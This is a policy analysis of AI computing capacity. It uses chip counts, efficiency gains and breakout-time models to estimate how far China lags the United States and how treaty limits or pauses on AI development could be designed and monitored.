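Capacity figures fail most clearly when used to predict dates. In the earlier full estimate, a developer finished a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2028. Suppose we instead want to know when the developer could have a model as capable as such a run would produce with the methods of January 2027. Better methods reduce the compute needed, so the developer can start sooner. The table changes only the efficiency gain and keeps every assumption about chips, sites and utilisation the same. It assumes the run uses the methods available when it starts.

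| Efficiency gain per year | Run starts | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Early June 2028 | Early December 2028 |
| 1.8-fold | Mid-November 2027 | Mid-May 2028 |
| 3-fold | Late August 2027 | Late February 2028 |
| 6-fold | Late June 2027 | Late December 2027 |
| 90-fold | Late March 2027 | Late September 2027 |

The 90-fold case is the efficiency growth needed to double the overall pace from 15-fold a year with no change in hardware growth. It is an extreme reading of METR's result. The forecast date moves by nearly five months between the 1.8-fold and 6-fold cases, both of which are within the range of published estimates. Leaving out efficiency makes the forecast about a year too late.

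Even the right row would only give the date when a certain amount of effective compute would be reached. Someone still has to judge what a model trained with that much compute could do, and the record of such judgements is poor. Pachocki, who could see the loss figures years before anyone outside OpenAI, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

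## Judging how soon a rival could catch up

American officials use estimates of China's computing capacity to judge how long the United States will stay ahead in AI, and this judgement affects domestic policy as well as export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody in Washington seemed to have a clear idea of how large a lead would be enough.

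Estimates of the current lead also vary. In 2025 the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, put it at three to six months, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying six to nine months. Both estimates compare models, while comparing chips gives a lead of two years or more. An analyst who predicts a rival's progress from chips therefore has to explain why the lead in models is shorter.

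### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

This method counts chips by location, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents across legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity.

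A second ChinaTalk estimate started from China's computing workload and reached the same number. It put the chips needed for inference and training at about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, which gives a total of about 2.8 million. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and that range would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. Because the result depends so much on this assumption, the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

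The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is about 1.9-fold growth, slower than the world's 2.5-fold, so on these figures China is falling further behind in chips.

American chips provide most of this capacity, and IFP expects them to make up about 65% of it in 2027. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of them. In 2026, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

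Rented capacity is the hardest part to count and could change the total most. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of those 9 million, they would be using 900,000, nearly a third of ChinaTalk's total for the country.

The size of the American advantage depends on what the analyst compares.

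| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Chips located in each country, sold since 2022 | About 7-fold |
| Compute available to the leading developers, including rented chips | About 16-fold |
| Largest American data centre against Huawei's at Horinger | 14- to 18-fold |
| AI computing power produced in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | 21- to 49-fold |

The 16-fold figure comes from IFP by way of ChinaTalk. The last row is another IFP estimate, and its range depends on whether the analyst rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

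These differences matter when a government bases policy on one of the ratios. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China is already over that cap if compute is counted by location (about 14%), but under it if the count covers only compute available to leading developers (about 6%).

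### China's own chips

The US Commerce Department's estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 is now out of date. ChinaTalk expects China to make roughly a million chips useful for AI in 2026, including 300,000 to 600,000 of Huawei's flagship Ascend 910C. Each 910C has about 76% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, so these would be equivalent to about 230,000 to 460,000 H100s. Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s in a single quarter of 2025.

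The Council on Foreign Relations tested whether rapid expansion could close the gap, assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The 2% figure may be too low. Unless Huawei's chips also get faster, it implies that Nvidia's output grows about 3.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei would still be far behind, at about 4%.

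High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to Huawei catching up with Nvidia. Only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a 99-fold advantage, so Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power. Smuggling in ten times its domestic memory supply would raise that to only 11%.

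### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

The researchers estimated the site's power using the cooling method described earlier. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts. The substation has a capacity of 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the estimate is plausible but uncertain.

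Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building's opening by the coloured smears on its cooling fans, which show that the blades were turning.

| Date | Event | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building operating | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building operating | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building operating | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Fourth building operating | 104,000 |
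| February 2028 (estimate) | Fifth building operating | 141,000 |

Identifying the chips was harder. The researchers inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation, and estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B. The result depends on estimates of Huawei's sales as well as the images.

The 7% figure comes from dividing 81,000 H100-equivalents by the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in August. By late November Colossus 2 had grown to 1,475,000, which lowers the share to about 5.5%. Once Horinger's fourth building opens, the share should return to 7%.

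Horinger has 18% of the IT power that Colossus 2 had in August, but only 7% of the computing capacity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation per watt, so comparing the two sites by power would badly underestimate the gap. This difference in efficiency also limits what China can gain from its plentiful electricity. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but Qian points out that it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

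One site is a weak basis for judging a whole country's computing capacity, because Huawei is building a similar campus at Wuhu and Chinese developers also train on rented chips abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. It also describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data to their rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

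### From a gap in chips to a lag in time

If two countries' capacity grows at the same rate, the time by which one lags the other is:

lag (years) = ln(size of the gap) ÷ ln(growth per year)

If the United States has seven times China's computing capacity and China's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, China would reach today's American capacity in about 2.1 years (ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5), in early 2029. If China's capacity grew only 1.9-fold a year, as IFP expects, it would take about three years.

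The largest sites support this estimate. Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, two years after Google's Papillion site, then the world's largest, reached 80,000.

The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese developers release the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours.

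Analysts make these measurements by taking a Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. The result doesn't predict how long Chinese developers will need to reach the best current American score. When the leaders are improving quickly, a lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

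A new release can change the comparison within weeks. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the gap as closed. K3 ranked third in the world that month but fell to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The two-year estimate is longer than the estimate of several months mostly because it leaves out improvements in methods. It assumes that China must have as many chips as the United States has now before it can match today's American models, but better methods will reduce the number it needs. If both countries can use the same methods, the time to catch up depends on the growth of effective compute, about 15-fold a year by the earlier estimate.

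| Gap in computing capacity | Lag at 2.5-fold growth | Lag at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (leading developers) | 36 months | 12 months |
| 7-fold (chips by location) | 25 months | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2-fold | 9 months | 3 months |

IFP estimated from the historical relation between compute and capability that a 16-fold gap in compute should produce a lag of about 13 months, close to the 12 months in the table. The 16-fold gap is the better one to use here because it compares the companies that train frontier models. The measured lag is about half the predicted lag.

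### Why Chinese models are closer than their chips suggest

The best-known explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this with another company's model without stealing it. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing this to American models. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

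IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would cut a 16-fold gap to 4-fold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that the stronger model generates the training data on American hardware, which leaves scarce Chinese chips free for other work. Other Chinese developers can then learn from the first developer's model.

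Researchers who train models doubt that distillation has such a large effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models give a new model's reasoning a very good start, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the strongest American models are too expensive to use as teachers throughout reinforcement learning and wouldn't help very much there. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

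IFP had little direct evidence, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. IFP's estimate of distillation's effect also explains the whole difference between the predicted and measured lags, leaving nothing for other causes. ChinaTalk lists several, including published research, stolen secrets, and training tasks that cost much less a few months after American companies first buy them. Chinese developers probably save many months by following American companies, but how much of that time distillation saves is uncertain.

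American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If distillation shortens the lag of Chinese models by six months, they should soon fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag could grow to nine months. The effect of the safeguards will be hard to isolate because the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips at almost the same time.

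Greater efficiency is another possible explanation. Epoch AI describes three ways a developer with few chips can get more from them: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, and using their models to help train its own. Only the first would let it take the lead, since the other two depend on methods or models that rivals already have. DeepSeek has produced important efficiency improvements, but American developers can copy those too, and they have more chips for experiments. Efficiency therefore better explains how China stays close than how it might overtake the United States.

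China could also concentrate its chips in fewer companies. The AI Futures Project imagined China bringing 10% of the world's compute into one national project while the leading American developer had 15 to 20%. The American developer would then have at most twice as much compute, a lead of about three months. This is a serious possibility, but it doesn't explain the current lag. The compute gap between the two countries' leading developers is wider than the gap between the countries, which suggests that China's best developers have access to a smaller share of their country's chips than America's do.

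Analysts date models by public release, which makes Chinese models seem closer to American ones than they are. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag for this reason, which would raise Epoch AI's average from seven months to about nine.

### The dispute over H200 sales

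In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still could not be sold to China.

Estimates of how many chips the rule would allow were fairly similar. CNAS (2026) calculated 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents including AMD's chips. IFP put the limit at up to a million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reported a similar number but described it as more than twice China's expected output of comparable chips. The two multiples differ mainly because they are based on different estimates of Chinese production.

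How much time a million H200s would save China depends on what they are compared with. By IFP's figures, they equal four years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate. They would add 36% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in April, an increase that would take about six months if China's capacity grew 1.9-fold a year. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that increase is worth only about six weeks of progress, and a single company that doubled its capacity with these chips would gain about three months.

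Opponents of the sales usually emphasise how they compare with Chinese production. They argue that the chips would add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's, because Beijing would keep requiring some buyers to use domestic chips. They also argue that the H200 still matters despite its age. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H200's generation. American customers were also short of chips, so someone else would probably have bought any chip sent to China.

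Supporters of chip sales to China are more concerned with the longer term. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The first argument deserves more weight, because a Chinese industry built around Huawei's chips and software would be harder for the United States to influence later, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in the sales. Production figures undercut the second argument, since China makes fewer advanced chips as well as weaker ones.

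Neither side's forecast has come true so far. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that American regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but that Chinese authorities had not let them buy the chips. The approvals had therefore added little or nothing to China's capacity. An analyst who included a million H200s in a January forecast would have made the same mistake as one who counts announced data centres as working.

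Beijing's refusal supports the opponents' view that Beijing would protect Huawei whatever Washington did. But the refusal also means that permission to sell was not enough to speed up China's progress, at least in the first half of 2026.

### What capacity figures can support

Capacity is a good guide to how many large training runs a rival can do. Under the earlier assumptions about utilisation and failures, Horinger would take about 200 days to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, while Colossus 2 would take about 11. Huawei's chips may perform worse than assumed. A country with sites like Horinger can still train a very large model, but it gets fewer attempts and waits longer for each result.

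The recent limits on rented chips provide a test of this. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that without any overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. These are predictions from unnamed sources, and companies may have other reasons for delay. If releases slow, models that need a large new pretraining run should be delayed most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to affect smaller updates first.

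Capacity also shows how widely a country can use AI once it has a good model. With 16 times the compute, American developers can serve far more customers or run far more research agents, even if a Chinese model is just as capable. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A strong Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that the controls have failed.

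Computing capacity is not enough to predict when China will match a particular American model. A six-month training run of 10^26 FLOP, larger than most of the runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models, would need less than 1% of China's capacity. Chinese developers already have enough chips for many such runs, so the date depends on when they have the methods and data. The measured lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and no one could have predicted from the number of chips alone where in that range the next model would fall.

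Anthropic argues that tighter controls on compute and distillation could help secure a commanding American lead by 2028. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and both sides use the same methods, a one-year lead requires 15 times the rival's compute, roughly the advantage American developers have now. A two-year lead would require 225 times as much. Keeping new methods from spreading would probably lengthen the lead more than any realistic widening of the chip gap.

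## Using ramp-up to set limits and warning times

Governments can also use estimates of ramp-up to set limits. They decide how much warning they want before a rival could reach a dangerous capability, then work out which limits would provide it. Nuclear negotiators set limits on uranium this way before anyone suggested it for AI.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped respecting the limits. Before the deal, the American government estimated this time at two to three months. It wanted at least a year, so that inspectors could discover a breakout and other countries could respond.

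Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate the kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Breakout time depends on the centrifuges and on how much enriched uranium the country already has:

breakout time (years) = (work needed for one bomb − work already stored in the uranium) ÷ work done per year

Enrichment is measured in separative work units. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, which could do roughly 4,600 units a year. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which had already taken around 900 units to enrich. The centrifuges would have needed about a year to do the remaining 4,500.

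Neither limit would have been enough alone. With a large stock of low-enriched uranium, the same centrifuges could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about four months. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded both its stock and its centrifuges, and in 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

### From centrifuges to chips

Each part of the calculation has a counterpart in AI, but none of them matches exactly.

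| Uranium | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Chips | Companies already own huge numbers of chips and use them for ordinary business |
| Enrichment work | Computation (FLOP) | Physics fixes the work a bomb needs, while better methods keep reducing the computation a capability needs |
| Enriched uranium | Trained weights | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them |
| Enough uranium for one bomb | A dangerous capability | Nobody knows how much computation this takes |

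Progress in AI is hard to undo because model weights can be copied. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and could no longer use it. But a developer that handed over its weights might still have a copy, and anyone can start from the best open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

AI progress also speeds up further progress. A model that is good at AI research helps its developer build the next model, whereas a country's first 10 kilograms of enriched uranium don't help it make the next 10 any faster. The last stage of progress toward a dangerous AI capability could therefore take much less time than the stage before it.

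Suppose a treaty limits each country to 100,000 H100-equivalents and treats 10^27 FLOP as the danger threshold for a training run. At the speeds used in the earlier estimates, a country using its full limit would take 322 days to reach that threshold. The table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model a year later.

| Change during the year | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 322 days |
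| Methods become 1.8 times as efficient | 179 days |
| Chips grow 2.5-fold | 129 days |
| Methods become 6 times as efficient | 54 days |
| Methods become 6 times as efficient and chips grow 2.5-fold | 21 days |

A fixed number of chips therefore doesn't give a fixed breakout time. If methods improved sixfold in a year, the treaty would then have to cut the limit to about 17,000 H100-equivalents to keep the original warning time. A treaty that also restricted research might slow this improvement but probably wouldn't stop it.

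### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies what happens when two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan concludes that the time available to respond to cheating still shrinks.

In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Compute therefore quadruples each year, which doubles research speed at a given level of capability.

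One country starts six months behind the other and catches up through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first, then more slowly because it has less left to learn, so closing the six-month gap takes 12 months.

Gan also gives a formula for the simpler case in which the follower's own research speed is constant:

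catch-up time (months) = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion's contribution to that of the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *u* at 3.9 and δ at about 13%, the catch-up time is 12 months.

In a mutual pause, neither country does capability research, so the gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it closes the gap sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months if it cheats from the start of the pause to 5.74 months if it begins two years in. This catch-up time is also the leader's response window, if the leader can restart its programme immediately.

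Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both respect the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If the other country catches the cheater in time, both race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same probability.

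A country will pay for monitoring only if the agreement is still worth more than racing after that cost. Cooperating is worth 2.5 and racing 1.0, a gain of 1.5, and Gan sets the cost so that neither country would pay for monitoring that finds a secret programme in less than 18 months on average. Monitoring at that limit is just fast enough to deter a secret programme when the response window is 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

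| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time in which monitoring must find a secret programme | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

In month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race.

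Although countries are deterred from cheating here, one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

The model also shows why a warning-time standard has to become stricter over time. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

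### How much weight the date can bear

Month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI. Gan chose the payoffs, the monitoring cost, the rate at which compute grows and the leader's own 12-month window for cheating. The falling catch-up time follows from the assumptions about research and compute, but the date also depends on the values and costs in the game. Gan doesn't present month 18.9 as an estimate of how long a real treaty would last.

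| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader could expect 55% of control after a race, rather than half | 10.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
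| Compute doubles every nine months | About 27 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The nine-month row is calculated from Gan's equations, fitted to the same initial gap and catch-up time. The assumed six-month doubling time means that capacity grows fourfold a year. OpenAI's capacity grew that fast in 2024 and 2025, but the world's supply of chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), supports the six-month figure with a study of training runs, whose use of computing can grow faster than installed capacity. At the slower rate measured for the world's chip supply, cooperation between the countries would be supportable for about eight months longer.

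In the model, neither country's research becomes more efficient during the pause. If secret work or published research led to better methods, a cheater would catch up faster than these figures suggest.

Overtaking a frozen rival also may not be enough for a cheater to win. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader's frozen model, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI better than top human experts. The short response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

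The danger of a race also matters, because a leader must be willing to restart development if it discovers cheating. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when one country develops at full speed, and a race raises it to 80% in Gan's simulation. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

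### What should a limit hold fixed?

Gan's clock runs because the agreement freezes capability but not chips. Other proposals fix different things, and each leaves something else free to grow.

| What the rule limits | What can still shorten the warning time |
|---|---|
| Installed chips | Better methods, and moving chips from customers to training |
| Additions of chips | Growth at the permitted rate, and better methods |
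| The size of training runs | More chips, and better methods |
| Capability | More chips, and methods that developers discover but don't use |
| The pace at which AI improves AI | Any of these, though more slowly |

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, the most detailed plan for limiting capability while the number of chips keeps growing. The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries would first declare their compute and stop new training runs. They would resume training after negotiations, with companies sharing their algorithms openly. A second pause would begin in 2035, when AI could outperform top human experts, and last until 2040.

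Plan A also limits how much compute can be added. Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries would use tradable compute permits to keep economic growth to one doubling a year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's supplement that compute would still grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

Forethought, a research organisation, worries about what happens if the agreement then breaks down. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves its successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make it about five times as fast. On this estimate, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root assumption, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. In either case, governments would have very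 little time to react.

The AI Futures Project proposes to solve this problem by putting each country's data centres where the other country can destroy them if it detects a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Even a few days of hesitation might give the violator enough time.

An alternative is to freeze hardware and let methods improve slowly. A secret programme would then have no more chips in month 24 than at the start, so Gan's clock would stop. But methods have recently contributed more to effective compute than chips have, and they spread more easily. Forethought also thinks larger models are probably a safer way to gain capability than new methods, because developers can keep the models' reasoning readable.

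On balance, Forethought would still start by freezing hardware. Governments could allow more chips later if that seemed safer, but would find it much harder to destroy existing data centres. This is a good reason to limit new computing capacity early, while there is less of it to give up.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a badly managed pause could leave the world worse off, because it would use up political support and leave more compute for a later race. The essay still says a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

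Another option is to limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would set FLOP thresholds, track chips, and check how owners use them. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. That ban matters because a fixed FLOP limit allows increasingly capable models as methods improve.

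Gan's companion paper compares six rules for slowing a single developer, and inspectors couldn't enforce any of them just by counting chips. To enforce a pause, they would need to know that no chips were training or improving models. To enforce minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, they would need to know how the developer classifies its work. A cap on monthly risk would require assessors to estimate the risk.

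The paper also calculates how much of a delay a developer can later recover. If compute quadruples during a one-year pause, the developer can repeat its planned research with one-eighth of its chips instead of half. At 2.5-fold growth, it would need one-fifth. It could use the spare chips for safety research or to go faster.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for American legislation. Amodei still regards a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

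Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the five principles. Developers would have to assess risks before training or using a frontier model, submit to tests and audits, and give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees. They would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model whose safety and security did not match its capability.

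None of these principles limits the number of chips at home, though Amodei would limit China's supply. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that his essay supports tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, and stronger protection for model weights and research secrets.

Gan's results suggest why the foreign measures matter. One of the six rules resembles Amodei's waiting period and makes a developer use an older model for its research. In Gan's simulation, this rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87% when a foreign rival keeps racing, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the rival catch up. The AI Futures Project's example of such a rule uses a nine-month lag, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have a smaller effect.

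The simulation also supports putting more effort into protecting methods. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 months, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. The size of the difference depends on Gan's calibration, in which diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If its capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 11% more chips after six weeks. A run planned for 180 days would then take about 162 days if it used all the extra capacity, and would finish about three and a half weeks late. Anthropic would still have six more weeks to improve safety before training starts, which is the reason it gave for the delay. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses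 new frontier models in research on their successors.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI can become. A regulator would need a reliable way to measure that gap, and Kaplan says that even pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, has drawbacks as a limit.

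### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Domestic law already uses limits based on the size of a training run, though mainly to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Two American rules used 10^26, but the government has revoked one and removed most of the other.

A developer can reach 10^25 FLOP in 180 days with only about 1,800 H100-equivalents. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above that threshold and two above 10^26 FLOP. They also forecast the numbers for the end of 2028.

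| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far, new models each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The forecast first projects total AI compute, then assumes that 30 to 40% of it will go into training released models. It divides that training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

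The forecast for 10^26 FLOP now looks rather high. Kumar and Manning expected AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year, but chip supply has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and even Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below that threshold. On the other hand, their data include only notable models, so they probably missed some smaller models above 10^25 FLOP. The number of models the law covers will also differ from the forecast, because some developers don't offer their models in Europe and some companies modify existing models.

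A fixed threshold catches more models each year because compute becomes cheaper and more plentiful, so regulators would have to raise it to keep the number of models steady. But models below the threshold also become more capable as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model trained three years from now with just under 10^25 FLOP could match one that would take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP today. To keep the permitted capability steady, regulators would have to lower the threshold.

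A threshold set relative to the largest training run covers a steady number of models, which helps an agency plan its staff, but it rises as the largest run grows. A model that needed testing one year might fall below the threshold the next, although it would be just as capable.

Epoch AI raises three objections to compute thresholds in an article written with Google DeepMind staff. The first is that some uses of compute add much more capability than others. The reasoning training that made OpenAI's o1 much more capable than GPT-4o probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

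Thresholds may also omit computation outside the main training run, such as the training of a larger model that a small one learns from. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating training data with another model took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. Regulators could partly fix this by counting more kinds of computation, and the European rules already count the compute used to generate training data. Regulators would still have to decide how much of a large model's training to assign to each model that learns from it.

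The third objection is that a model's abilities depend on how people use it. Coding tools, web search and more computation for each answer can make it more capable without further training. No method of counting training FLOP can measure these gains.

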